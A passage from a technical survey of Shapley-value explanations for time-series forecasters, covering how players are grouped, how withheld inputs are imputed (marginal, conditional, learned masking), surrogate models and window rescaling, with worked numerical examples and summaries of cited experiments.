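But the segment boundaries depend on changes in the input, which may have little to do with how the model uses that input. A model can rely on lag 24 even if nothing unusual happened at that hour. The method also finds new segments for every window it explains, so a user must spread each segment's attribution over individual time steps before averaging across forecasts.

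Simple segments may work as well as elaborate ones. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared eight ways of dividing a series, using four classifiers and five datasets. The number of segments affected explanation quality more than the method of placing them, and segments of equal length did as well as or better than most of the more elaborate alternatives. The study did not include forecasting models.

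### Why the choice of players changes the credit

Merging inputs can change their total credit. Suppose a demand forecasting model adds 6 units when the latest and previous values are both high and tomorrow is a working day. Replacing any of these three inputs with its baseline removes all 6 units.

If the two lags and the working day are three separate players, whichever enters last receives all 6 units. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each receives 2 units on average, and the two lags together receive 4. If the two lags form one player, that player and the working day are each last in half of the orders, so each receives 3 units, even though the model and the forecast are the same.

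This happens only when three or more inputs act together. If the 6 units had depended only on the latest value and the working day, each would have received 3, whether or not the previous value was merged with the latest. For a model with only single and pairwise effects, a group's attribution equals the sum of its members' attributions if the imputation stays the same. Linear forecasters with mean replacement are the simplest case.

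Choi and colleagues merged the countries in their volatility model into Europe, North America and Asia, and found that each region's attribution was very close to the sum of its countries' attributions. Weak higher-order effects would explain this result. The objection to adding up SHAP values afterwards therefore matters most for models in which many inputs interact.

The Owen value provides both group totals and attributions for the individual members. It averages only over orders in which the members of a group enter one directly after another. In the demand example, with the two lags as a group, it gives the working day 3 units and each lag 1.5. The lags' attributions add up to the 3 units the group would have received as a single player.

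*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses Owen values, a version of Shapley values for grouped players, to explain classifiers, including several of heart signals. For heart signals, each group is a part of the heartbeat that cardiologists recognise, and its members are features such as the height and width of a spike. A patient's age and sex are separate players, so the method measures their influence on the same scale as the signal's. A forecasting model's lags could be grouped in the same way, with one group for each variable and static inputs such as a shop's location as separate players.

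### Spreading a group's credit over its time steps

Users often want to plot attributions for each time step even when the players were longer segments. The simplest way is to give every step its segment's full attribution, but the step values then do not add up to that attribution. Papadeas and colleagues instead divide the segment's attribution by its number of steps.

Whether a segment's attribution is copied to each of its time steps or divided among them can change how the steps rank. Suppose a three-step segment has an attribution of 0.6 and a one-step segment has 0.3. Copying gives each step of the longer segment 0.6, so they rank above the single step, but dividing gives them 0.2 each, so they rank below it. In the classifier experiments, dividing improved the evaluation scores in most cases, especially when segment lengths were very uneven.

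Dividing a region's credit equally among its time steps preserves the total but adds no information about timing. If both values in the two-lag example are 1.5, the history treated as one player receives 1.35, and an equal split gives each lag 0.675. When each lag is a separate player, the latest value receives 0.90 and the previous value 0.45. Menadjiev and colleagues instead divide a region's credit according to how much the model's output changes when they mask each time step, but the resulting step values are not Shapley values.

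### Estimating attributions for single cells

Zhao and colleagues make every cell a player and estimate the attributions by sampling orders of entry. Their payoff is the reduction in squared error, but the procedure works the same way when the payoff is the forecast:

1. Replace all 336 cells by their training means and run the model.
2. Put the cells in a random order and restore their observed values one at a time, running the model after each. The change in the payoff is the contribution of the cell just restored.
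3. Start again from the training means and restore the cells in exactly the reverse order.
4. Average each cell's two contributions, then repeat with new random orders and average over all the pairs.

Each order takes 337 runs of the model and yields a contribution for every cell. Zhao and colleagues use 32 pairs of orders for their main results, which takes 21,568 runs for each input window. Each run returns the whole 24-hour forecast, so the same runs can be used to estimate contributions at every horizon step. The estimates are right on average because the Shapley value is an average over random orders.

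Averaging an order with its reverse helps because it splits each pair's joint effect evenly. The payoff can be written as a sum of effects, with one for each cell, an additional joint effect for some pairs, a further one for some groups of three, and so on. A cell's own effect is the same in every order. A pair's joint effect goes entirely to the cell that enters second, which is a different cell in the reverse order, so averaging gives each cell half, which is also its Shapley share. When there are only single and pairwise effects, one order and its reverse therefore give the exact Shapley values, however many cells there are.

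In the demand example, one order and its reverse are not enough to divide the credit correctly among the three inputs. In the order latest value, previous value, working day, the working day receives all 6 units. In the reverse order, the latest value receives them. Averaging the two orders gives 3, 0 and 3 instead of 2, 2 and 2, because the previous value is never last. Averaging over more pairs of orders, with different inputs in the middle, gradually corrects this.

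Linear forecasters have only single and pairwise effects even when the payoff is squared error. Let $e_0$ be the error with all cells replaced by their means, and let $q_c$ be the amount by which restoring cell $c$ changes the forecast. In a linear model, this amount does not depend on the other cells, so the payoff of a coalition $S$ is

$$v(S)=-\Bigl(e_0-\sum_{c\in S}q_c\Bigr)^2$$

Multiplying out the square gives terms with one $q$ and terms with two, but none with three.

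Zhao and colleagues confirmed this with DLinear, a linear forecaster, on three datasets. One pair of orders gave the exact values, while two unrelated random orders, which took the same amount of computation, gave relative errors of 30% to 67%. They also tested an LSTM and a Transformer on each dataset, measuring the error against estimates from 128 pairs. In five of these six cases, the error was 6% to 24% with one pair and 5% or less with 32 pairs. In the sixth, a Transformer that forecast exchange rates, the error was still 36% with 32 pairs. A user can detect such a case by repeating the calculation with different random orders.

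### A test with planted lags

Zhao and colleagues also compared several kinds of player on simulated data. Each window had eight variables and 24 steps, numbered from 0 for the oldest to 23 for the latest. The target was the average of one variable over steps 8 to 10 plus the average of another over steps 16 to 18, with some noise. They trained an LSTM on these data and computed the centre of each variable's attributions, the average step weighted by attribution size. The correct centres for the two variables in the target were 9 and 17.

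ShapG reduces the number of coalitions by letting each player interact only with its neighbours in a graph, which introduces a bias. PAX-TS doesn't form coalitions. It changes cells by different amounts and records the effect on the forecast.

| Method | Players or units | Centres found (true: 9 and 17) | Model runs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapG | Whole variables | None | 5,900 | 1.3 |
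| WindowSHAP | Time windows | None for single variables | 25,000 | 0.2 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | Variable groups over segments | 13.0 and 11.5 | 800 | 64.2 |
| PAX-TS | Cells | 9.4 and 15.2 | 111,000 | 0.7 |
| ShapG | Cells | 9.7 and 16.3 | 706,000 | 23.6 |
| TempShap, 3 pairs of orders | Cells | 9.4 and 16.4 | 111,000 | 0.5 |

ShapG with whole variables ranked the two relevant variables first, but it could not show when they mattered. Only the methods that scored single cells located both places. TempShap's sampling came close to the true centres with the same number of runs as PAX-TS, while ShapG needed over six times as many.

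GroupSegment-SHAP ran the model least often but took longest, because it spent most of its time finding the groups. It also had little chance of finding the right segments, since the simulated values had the same distribution at every step and there were no changes to detect. The centre of its credit for the second variable, 11.5, is the middle of the window, as it would be if the credit were spread evenly.

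The simulation also favoured cells because the values at different steps were independent, so no neighbouring step could substitute for the planted ones. Real lags are usually correlated, and a model can divide its weight among them almost arbitrarily. When Zhao and colleagues applied their method to real weather, transformer temperature and exchange rate data, most of the profiles over time were nearly flat. The profiles' centres lay between 11.4 and 14.3 in all nine combinations of dataset and model. Single cells allow precise timing, but a model may not rely on specific steps in its window.

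### Two variables with the same information

A second simulation tested how the choice of players affects the credit given to redundant inputs. Two of eight variables were noisy copies of one signal that determined the target, and the other six were noise. Zhao and colleagues defined the pair's joint value as the increase in squared error when they replaced both copies with their means. They calculated what percentage of this value each method gave to the pair.

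One of the methods was leave-one-out, which withholds a single input and records how much worse the forecast becomes. This gives the copies too little credit. Suppose the two copies are identical, the signal has variance 1, and the model forecasts the target perfectly by averaging the copies. Replacing one copy with its mean of 0 halves the forecast and gives an error variance of 0.25, while replacing both gives an error variance of 1. Leave-one-out therefore credits each copy with 0.25, for a total of 0.5, which is half of the joint value. The Shapley calculation gives a copy 0.75 if it enters first and 0.25 if it enters second. Each copy receives the average, 0.5, so the total is the full joint value of 1.

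The experiment gave similar results (means and standard deviations over ten runs):

| Correlation between the copies | Leave-one-out | Cell players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% ± 3 | 104% ± 8 |
| 0.80 | 42% ± 8 | 109% ± 10 |
| 0.20 | 84% ± 32 | 72% ± 47 |

At a correlation of 0.20, the copies share little information, and the two methods are indistinguishable given the variation between runs.

Zhao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with whole variables as players. Eight players form only 256 coalitions, so the Shapley values were exact. Yet the pair received 347% of its joint value, with a standard deviation of 124 percentage points. The split between the two copies was uneven and changed from run to run.

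A share can exceed 100% because the joint value measures the loss when the six noise variables are present, while a Shapley value also averages over coalitions in which some of them are missing. Zhao and colleagues give two reasons why the result differs so much from the one for cells. First, the coalitions are different because a variable's 24 cells now enter or leave together. Second, withholding the entire history of one copy while keeping the other creates inputs very unlike the training data. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

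In the demand example, apart from sampling error, the extra credit must come from effects in which three or more cells act together, some from the pair and some from the noise variables. This is because effects that involve only the pair's cells are credited to the pair under either choice of players, and an effect between one of the pair's cells and one noise cell is split equally under both. The noise variables have no bearing on the target, so the extra credit probably reflects how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. With a linear forecaster and mean replacement, the pair would have received the same credit under both choices.

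### Explaining a simpler copy of the forecaster

The players can also be quantities that the forecaster never received as separate inputs. In *TsSHAP*, Raykar, Jati and colleagues (2023) explain a surrogate, a second model trained to imitate the forecaster. They first collect the forecasts that the original model would have made at many past dates, using only the data available at the time. They then train XGBoost to predict these forecasts, not the actual outcomes, from familiar features such as recent lags, the value one season earlier, rolling averages, calendar variables, holidays and a trend. Finally, they apply TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, to the surrogate.

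The method works for any forecaster that can produce forecasts for past dates, and its explanations are easy to read. For a model of weekly jeans sales that repeats last year's value, it gave most of the credit to sales 52 weeks earlier. For a model that averages the last six values, it identified the six-week average as one feature, whereas a method that treats each lag separately would have reported six numbers.

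In these two cases, the user already knew how the forecaster worked. The surrogate was less accurate for complicated forecasters, which need explaining most. Across five datasets, its average percentage error in reproducing the forecasts was at most 2% for a model that repeats the last value, 6% to 19% for Prophet, a model with trend, seasonal and holiday components, and 12% to 21% for an XGBoost forecaster. The SHAP values add up to the surrogate's forecast, so these larger errors leave part of the original forecast unexplained.

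A surrogate must reproduce the forecasts accurately to explain them well, but even an accurate one can give the wrong explanation. Suppose the surrogate for the two-lag forecaster is the near-tied rule 0.9 × latest value. It reproduces 96.6% of the variance of the original forecasts but gives no credit to the previous value. A surrogate can also credit the month or a holiday for a pattern that the forecaster took from its lags.

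Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, tried to check the attributions directly. They used LightGBM, another program for boosted trees, to train a surrogate that imitated an ensemble built by the software AutoGluon to forecast daily sales in 70 departments of Walmart stores. They then added an artificial price variable with a known effect on demand. In their illustration, a price rise from $10 to $11 lowers sales by 10 units. After they retrained the surrogate on the altered data, its SHAP values for price had a correlation of 0.961 with the true effects.

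This shows that the surrogate and TreeSHAP can recover a simple effect in the data. It is weaker evidence about the ensemble, because the procedure retrains the surrogate and checks the result against the planted effect rather than against how the ensemble uses price. Correlation also ignores scale, and the SHAP values and the true effects were on different scales. Zhao and Ma caution that the test covers the separate effect of one variable and provides little evidence about interactions among the others.

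They also found that the surrogate imitated the ensemble less well when a series was close to random noise, so explanations are least reliable for the series that are hardest to forecast. Zhao and Ma suggest measuring how predictable each series is and flagging explanations for any that are no more predictable than noise.

When the surrogate's forecast differs from the ensemble's, Zhao and Ma optionally multiply all the SHAP values by the same factor so that they add up to the ensemble's forecast minus the baseline. They acknowledge that this correction has no theoretical basis. In the two-lag example, with a latest value of 1 and a previous value of 2, the one-lag surrogate forecasts 0.9 and the original model forecasts 1.2, so the factor is 4/3. The attributions change from 0.9 and 0 to 1.2 and 0. Their sum is now correct, but the previous value still receives no credit, although it supplied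 half of the original forecast.

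## Replacing the inputs that are withheld

Most forecasting models cannot run on part of an input window, so the user has to supply values for the withheld inputs, and the choice of values affects the attributions. In the two-lag example, replacing each withheld lag with its mean gave both lags an attribution of 0.6. Estimating each withheld lag from the one kept gives the latest value 0.214 and the previous value 0.986, for the same model and forecast.

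### Fixed values and draws from the data

The fastest imputation method replaces each withheld input with a fixed value, usually zero or the training mean. It needs only one model run per coalition, but the attributions then explain how the window differs from that value, so the value has to make sense. Zero would be a poor choice for demand on a power grid, for example, because it would mean a blackout. No fixed value suits the day of the week. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* points out that a week can start on any day, so no sequence of weekdays is more typical than another, and that a sequence of seven Mondays never occurs.

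Replacing a withheld input with its mean can mislead even when the mean is an ordinary value. Suppose a model adds one unit of demand for every degree the temperature is above or below 15, because people use heating or cooling. If half the days are at 5 degrees and half at 25, the mean is 15, where the model adds nothing. The model adds 10 units on every real day, so mean replacement gives temperature an attribution of 10 every day, even though its effect never varies.

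Drawing the withheld inputs at random from background data, such as the training windows, avoids this. The payoff is the average forecast over $m$ draws:

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f\bigl(x_S,\;x^{(i)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Here $x_S$ holds the observed values of the kept inputs, and $x^{(i)}_{\bar S}$ holds the values of the withheld inputs in background window $i$. In the temperature example, the baseline becomes 10 and the attribution becomes 0. The resulting attributions are marginal Shapley values, because the method draws the withheld inputs without conditioning on the kept ones. For a linear forecaster, mean replacement gives the same values.

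The draws often produce windows that could not occur. In the two-lag example, if the values are normally distributed, 95% of those following a 2 lie between about 0.7 and 2.7, but only about a quarter of random draws from the whole series fall in that range. Drawing each calendar column separately can put Friday noon straight after Monday midnight. A neural network's response to such windows may have nothing to do with its forecasts for real ones.

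Random draws also take a lot of computation. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues report that a model with 2,184 input values needs 4,368,000 runs per explanation, using ten random orders in both directions with 100 draws each. Replacing whole blocks of values takes fewer runs and produces more realistic inputs. They also tried a version that replaces a day of electricity load with 24 consecutive hours from the training data and shifts all the weekdays by the same number of days, which took 26,000 runs. Each replaced series was realistic by itself, but a January load curve could still appear next to July temperatures.

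### Using one lag to fill in another

Conditional imputation draws the withheld inputs from their distribution given the inputs that are kept. In the two-lag example, neighbouring values have a correlation of 6/7, so the best linear estimate of one lag is 6/7 times the other. A latest value of 1 gives an estimate of 0.857 for the previous value, and a previous value of 2 gives an estimate of 1.714 for the latest value. Because the forecaster is linear, using these estimates gives the same payoffs as averaging the forecasts over many draws.

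| Lags kept | Latest value used | Previous value used | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latest only | 1 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Previous only | 1.714 | 2 | 1.629 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

The previous value adds 1.629 if it enters first and 1.2 − 0.857 = 0.343 if it enters second, an average of 0.986. The latest value adds 0.857 if it enters first and 1.2 − 1.629 = −0.429 if it enters second, an average of 0.214. Its contribution is negative when it enters second because the expected value after a 2 is 1.714, and the series has fallen to 1.

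The latest value's small attribution therefore combines two opposite effects. By itself, a latest value of 1 raises the forecast because it suggests that the series is above its mean. Once the previous value is known to be 2, the same latest value lowers the forecast. Mean replacement cannot show the second effect because it compares the latest value with 0 in both orders.

### True to the model or true to the data

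Conditional imputation can give a nonzero attribution to an input that the model does not use. For the same window, a model that forecasts 0.9 × the latest value predicts 0.9. When only the previous value is known, the expected latest value is 1.714 and the expected forecast is 1.543. The conditional attributions are 0.129 for the latest value and 0.771 for the previous one, although changing the previous value never changes this model's forecast.

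*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the dispute this causes. Marginal values are true to the model in that an input the model ignores gets zero, while conditional values are true to the data in that they reflect the information each input carries about the others. The three near-tied forecasters, which all predict 1.35 when both lags are 1.5, show the appeal of conditional values. In each pair, the attribution for the latest value comes first.

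| Forecaster | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 × latest + 0.3 × previous | 0.90, 0.45 | 0.71, 0.64 |
| 0.3 × latest + 0.6 × previous | 0.45, 0.90 | 0.64, 0.71 |
| 0.9 × latest | 1.35, 0 | 0.77, 0.58 |

The marginal attributions differ widely across the three models because they follow each model's coefficients. The conditional attributions are similar because the correlation between the lags is the same for all three. An analyst who wants to know which lags carry information about a series' future may prefer the conditional attributions, since the choice among models with nearly equal accuracy is partly accidental. An analyst checking whether a particular model relies on a faulty sensor needs the marginal ones.

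Chen and colleagues support each side with an experiment. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and replaced each applicant's highest-ranked inputs with their means, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when inputs were ranked by marginal values than by conditional ones. This was almost inevitable, because the model was linear on the scale they measured, and marginal values in a linear model describe exactly the effect of setting an input to its mean.

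The second experiment used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a LASSO, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional rankings found more of the 40 genes than marginal rankings did, because they gave some credit to genes the model had dropped. Changing the penalty so that correlated genes shared the weight also helped, because marginal values then spread the credit too.

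Jullum and colleagues favour conditional values, objecting that marginal ones rely on the model's output for implausible combinations of inputs, where that output has little practical relevance. Rozenfeld (2024) concludes the opposite in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, arguing that both approaches make hidden assumptions about missing causal information and that those behind the conditional approach are unsound. Other variants require the user to state the causal order.

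Conditional values also depend on which unused inputs the user includes as players. When Chen and colleagues explained a mortality model trained without body mass index, adding that index as a player gave it credit and reduced the credit of the other inputs. This can help reveal whether a model relies on stand-ins for a variable its designers left out. But a demand forecaster that never receives the temperature could also appear to depend on it.

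### Estimating the conditional distributions

The two-lag example has a known correlation, whereas real users have to estimate how their inputs depend on one another. The *shapr* package that Jullum and colleagues describe offers several ways to do this:

- The empirical method draws from training windows in proportion to how closely they match the kept inputs. It has little to work with when the window is unlike anything in the training data.
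- The Gaussian method assumes that all inputs jointly follow a normal distribution, which gives a formula for the withheld ones. A related method based on copulas keeps each input's own distribution and applies the assumption only to the dependence between inputs.
- Generative methods use decision trees or a neural network to learn the distribution. The trees need a separate fit for every coalition, so they become impractical with many players.
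- Regression methods skip the draws and train a model to predict the forecast directly from the kept inputs.

The package compares the methods by the average squared difference between the actual forecasts and the estimated payoffs over many coalitions. The method with the smallest difference is closest to the true conditional payoffs. The lowest achievable difference is unknown, so the score can rank the methods but cannot show how close the best one comes to the true payoffs. One variant of TreeSHAP, which follows the splits in the trees, aims to estimate conditional values, but Jullum and colleagues say it is often severely biased.

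The R version of the package has a dedicated function for forecasts. As Lachmann and Jullum explain in *explain_forecast function*, the user supplies the series, the number of lags and the forecast horizon. If the model has covariates, the function also needs their values for the steps being forecast. It estimates the conditional distributions from windows in the training data. The dependence between lags is the same whichever future step the user wants to explain, so for a model that uses only lags, the same imputed windows can be used for every horizon step.

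By default, the function treats all lags of a variable as one player. In one of Jullum and colleagues' examples, a model forecasts temperature from its past values and wind speed. For the next day, past temperatures contributed −8.90 degrees and wind speed −1.05 degrees relative to a baseline of 15.3 degrees, giving a forecast of 5.35 degrees. Users who want to know which past day mattered have to turn off the grouping.

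With the two-lag forecaster, this default would leave only one player, so no coalition would require the model to run on part of the history. The choice between marginal and conditional values matters only when the history is divided or the model has other inputs.

### Forecasting the missing lags

A forecasting model already estimates each value from earlier ones, so its own predictions can replace the withheld inputs. *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado, 2026) uses this idea to measure how much a model relies on each lag over a whole test set.

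Their first measure, the autorelevance function, replaces one lag at a time with a linear regression prediction from the other lags. It records either the mean squared change in the forecast or the increase in squared error. In the two-lag example, the variance of one lag given the other is 1 − (6/7)² = 0.265. The mean squared change is 0.6² × 0.265 = 0.096 for the latest value and 0.3² × 0.265 = 0.024 for the previous one. In this example, these values match the losses from deleting each lag and refitting the forecaster, but computing them requires no retraining.

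Their second measure, the partial autorelevance function, is a Shapley calculation. In its error-based form, the payoff is the reduction in mean squared error compared with replacing every lag by the training mean, and the shares add up to 1. When conditional estimates replace the withheld lags in the two-lag example, the latest value alone reduces the error variance by 0.735, the previous value alone by 0.663, and both together by 0.759, which gives shares of about 55% and 45%. Under the first measure, the latest value was four times as relevant as the previous one, because that measure leaves out information that both lags carry.

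For this second measure, Cardenas and colleagues recommend filling withheld lags with the forecaster's own one-step forecasts. They found that this gave clearer results than linear regression for nonlinear series and complicated models. They also warn that a poor forecaster fills the gaps with poor values, which can make the relevance scores misleading.

In their first test, they simulated 1,000 observations of a series in which each value was 0.4 times the value one step before, minus 0.5 times the value three steps before, plus noise. Lag 2 had no direct effect. They then fitted a standard linear time series model and an LSTM. Lags 1 and 3 had the highest scores on both measures for both models, and lag 2 scored close to zero on the first measure for the linear model.

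The test is easier than it looks because the positive and negative effects nearly cancel, leaving a correlation of only −0.04 between values two steps apart. Even by itself, lag 2 is therefore almost useless for predicting the next value. With ideal conditional imputation, its share of the second measure would be about 4%. If the coefficient on lag 3 were +0.5 instead of −0.5, the correlation would be 0.65 and lag 2's share would rise to about 23%, although lag 2 would still have no direct effect. The second measure therefore cannot reliably distinguish a lag that the model uses from one that is only correlated with it.

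Cardenas and colleagues also used the classic monthly counts of airline passengers. After they removed the trend and the yearly pattern, both a standard seasonal model and a neural network relied most on lags 1, 12 and 13, as expected. Lag 9 also scored highly for the network, but this can't be checked against a known answer.

### Imputing forward in time

A one-step forecast fills in a withheld value using only older values. Anokhina, Jürß and Liò (2026), in *DynSHAP*, use a similar approach for survival models, which predict from a patient's medical history when an event such as death or a diagnosis will occur. They divide the history into time bins and treat each measurement in each bin as a player. Their Temporal DynSHAP version replaces withheld measurements in the first bin with values drawn at random from other patients. For later bins, it uses a linear model to predict each measurement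 from all measurements in the previous bin, then adds random noise.

Imputing withheld values only from earlier ones changes the attributions. In the two-lag example, a withheld latest value is still imputed from the previous one, so the forecast from the previous value alone is 1.629. A withheld previous value has nothing before it, so it is drawn from the background data and averages 0, which lowers the forecast from the latest value alone from 0.857 to 0.6. The attributions become 0.086 for the latest value and 1.114 for the previous one. The previous value receives even more credit than with full conditional imputation because it is used to impute the latest value but is no longer imputed from it.

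Anokhina and colleagues tested Temporal DynSHAP on simulated patients, for whom they could calculate conditional attributions from the true distributions. For DySurv, a recurrent survival model, its error was about half that of the marginal versions (0.0032 against 0.0064). For another network, Dynamic-DeepHit, its error was about twice theirs (0.0273 against 0.0135) and about the same as that of random numbers (0.0265). A good imputation rule therefore does not guarantee good attributions for every model.

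The linear model can also estimate dependence where there is none. On data whose values were independent over time, the marginal versions matched the exact attributions when the model being explained was linear, while Temporal DynSHAP had an error of 0.05. For Dynamic-DeepHit on real data from patients with liver disease, the marginal version gave nearly all the credit to the last time bin, while the temporal version gave more of it to earlier bins. Conditional imputation would spread the credit this way even if the model used only the last bin, provided the last measurements are predictable from earlier ones.

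### Training a forecaster to work with missing inputs

Imputation is unnecessary if the forecaster can run without the withheld inputs. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues designed SHAPformer for this purpose. It is a Transformer that uses one week of hourly data to forecast the next. Each past day of the target is a group of inputs, and so is each covariate.

The network removes a group through its attention mechanism, which combines information from several sources by taking a weighted average. Source $i$ has a score $a_i$ and receives the weight

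$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Setting $a_i$ to minus infinity makes the weight exactly zero, so nothing from that source reaches the forecast. The weights of the remaining sources still add up to 1. An ordinary Transformer might behave erratically with sources missing, so Hertel and colleagues hide each group with 50% probability in every training example to teach the network to forecast from any subset.

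This training leads to conditional payoffs, because a network can keep its squared error low with some inputs hidden only by predicting the average outcome given the visible inputs. With the two-lag series, a perfectly trained network would forecast 0.857 from the latest value alone and 1.629 from the previous value alone, which gives attributions of 0.214 for the latest value and 0.986 for the previous one.

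Hertel and colleagues compared SHAPformer with an ordinary Transformer explained in three ways. Kernel SHAP works from sampled coalitions, PermutationSHAP works from random orders of entry, and their version of WindowSHAP uses the block replacements described earlier. On electricity load data from the German grid operator TransnetBW, the results were as follows:

| Measure | SHAPformer | Transformer with Kernel SHAP | Transformer with PermutationSHAP | Transformer with WindowSHAP |
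|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error (megawatts) | 265.9 | 263.1 | 263.1 | 263.1 |
| Training time (hours) | 3.46 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Time per explanation (seconds) | 0.60 | 137 | 484 | 3.54 |
| Variation in importance between training runs (percentage points) | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

SHAPformer's forecasts were about 1% less accurate than the Transformer's on these data and about 8% more accurate on electricity prices. It explained a load forecast roughly 800 times as fast as PermutationSHAP, but most of that gain came from grouping the inputs, since WindowSHAP, which also groups them, was 137 times as fast as PermutationSHAP. SHAPformer's faster explanations make up for its extra training time after about 24 explanations compared with PermutationSHAP, and after about 3,900 compared with WindowSHAP. SHAPformer runs every coalition, so each additional group doubles the work.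 On simulated data with 14 groups, it took 21.9 seconds, compared with 7.8 for WindowSHAP.

To check attributions against known values, Hertel and colleagues wrote rules that generated a simulated load series from the hour, weekday, month, holidays and other inputs, then applied SHAP to the rules themselves. When they withheld an input, they replaced it only with values consistent with the inputs they kept. SHAPformer's importance scores differed from the correct ones by 1.6 percentage points on average, compared with 5.4 for WindowSHAP, 8.0 for PermutationSHAP and 11.1 for Kernel SHAP. SHAPformer also assigned almost no importance to two inputs that were pure noise, but it underestimated the effect of the month.

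These correct attributions account for the dependence between inputs, as conditional values do, while the competing methods draw withheld inputs independently of the ones kept. Those methods would therefore have failed to match the correct attributions even if they had explained their own model perfectly. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that faithful explanations of a model that had learned different patterns would not match their benchmark.

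The methods' results also differed on the German load data. SHAPformer attributed the most importance to the past week's load, followed by the weekday and the hour. PermutationSHAP and WindowSHAP ranked the hour and the weekday highest and attributed much less to past load. But they were applied to a different network, which had not been trained to forecast without its calendar inputs. SHAPformer had to infer the daily pattern from past load whenever the hour was withheld, which increases past load's Shapley value. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of the explanation method.

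Hertel and colleagues argue that SHAPformer's explanations are true to both the model and the data. They are true to the model in that every payoff is a forecast the model actually makes. But users normally run the model with all its inputs, and the attributions also reflect its forecasts when some inputs are missing. Suppose a network trained in this way ignores the previous value whenever it has the latest one. The previous value would still receive credit from coalitions that include it but not the latest value, even though changing it would never alter a forecast made from the full window.

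### Explaining foundation models by leaving inputs out

Time series foundation models can also forecast from partial inputs, without special training by the user. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* explains how two such models, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, make day-ahead forecasts of electricity load in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. The players are four blocks of past load (the last day, the rest of the last week, the three weeks before that, and everything older) and three covariates: temperature, sunlight, and a flag for Sundays and holidays. These seven players form 128 coalitions, few enough to run the models on every one.

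The way to withhold a load value depends on its position in the history. The user withholds the oldest values by shortening the history. Values in the middle or at the end are marked as missing for Chronos-2, while for TabPFN-TS the user deletes the affected rows. Withheld covariates are removed from the input entirely. Neither model can run with every input withheld, so the baseline is the average load over roughly the past year. An explanation took 5 seconds for Chronos-2 and about 6 minutes for TabPFN-TS.

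Past load received 89% of the total credit for Chronos-2 and 87% for TabPFN-TS. Yet adding the covariates reduced Chronos-2's mean absolute error by 27%, from 214 to 156 megawatts. The covariates received little credit partly because they matter mostly on particular days, such as holidays or days when the weather changes. The baseline probably contributes too. It is the same for every hour, so the ordinary rise and fall of demand over the day counts as a departure from it, and past load supplies most of that pattern. The covariates' 11% share of the credit for Chronos-2 therefore does not measure their share of the model's accuracy.

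The explanations also showed that TabPFN-TS used the holiday flag to lower its forecasts on Sundays and raise them on Mondays, whereas Chronos-2 mostly inferred the weekly pattern from past load.

TabPFN-TS can run on a short history, but it needed at least two weeks of data to beat a simple rule that repeats the last day of the same type. Some coalitions contain only the last day's load, so its attributions partly reflect how poorly it forecasts with so little data. This may be why load from more than four weeks ago received a larger share of the credit for TabPFN-TS (29%) than for Chronos-2 (24%).

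### When the model rescales each window

Many forecasting networks subtract the input window's mean from every value and divide by the window's standard deviation, then reverse both steps on the forecast. This helps with series whose level changes over time. It also means replacing one value changes what the network receives for all the others.

Take a window with the values 8, 8, 12 and 12, where the training mean is 4 because the series has grown.

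| Window | Mean | Standard deviation | Values the network receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 12, 12 | 10 | 2 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| 8, 8, 12, 4 | 8 | 2.83 | 0, 0, 1.41, −1.41 |

The second row replaces only the last value, but all four of the network's inputs change. The two 8s were below the window's average and are now equal to it. The last value's contribution therefore includes the effect of rescaling the other three, even if the network itself gives the last position no weight. In an extreme case, a network might output 0 for every window. Reversing the rescaling turns that 0 into a forecast of 10, the window's mean. Mean replacement then gives the four values attributions of 1, 1, 2 and 2, although none of them affects the network's output.

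Leaving the value out can still change the other inputs. If the model calculates the mean and standard deviation from the remaining 8, 8 and 12, the network receives −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 instead of −1, −1 and 1. The same can happen in a foundation model that rescales the history it receives, so withholding the last day may change the scaled values of all the earlier days.

The user could instead calculate the mean and standard deviation once from the full window and keep them fixed. But the remaining values would then reveal the withheld one, because the rescaled values in a full window always add up to zero. If three of the rescaled values in a four-value window are −1, −1 and 1, the fourth must be 1. A model that has learned to use this could recover information that the calculation is supposed to hide. A partial remedy is to treat the window's mean and standard deviation as separate players,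 and to replace them with typical training values when they are withheld. The mean then receives credit for the series' overall level and the cells for the shape of the window, although the cells' rescaled values still depend on one another.

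## Attributing later forecast steps, recursive forecasts and forecast errors

Most forecasting models predict several steps, and an input can affect each step differently. For example, if a sales model has learned that promotions bring purchases forward, today's promotion might raise tomorrow's forecast by 10 units and lower the next day's by 10. The promotion's attributions over the two days add up to 0, the same total as for an input the model doesn't use. Averaging their absolute values gives 10, which shows that the promotion matters but not that it moves sales from the second day to the first. A separate attribution for each input at each horizon step shows both.

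Summing is still right when the user cares about the total. A manager who orders stock for both days at once wants to know what changes total sales, and the promotion leaves them unchanged. Because Shapley values are additive, the attributions for a weighted average of outputs are the same weighted average of the attributions for each output. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026), a neural network estimate of trend inflation, relies on this. Its trend is a weighted average of monthly network outputs, so the trend's Shapley values are the same weighted average of the monthly Shapley values.

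### A grid of inputs and horizon steps

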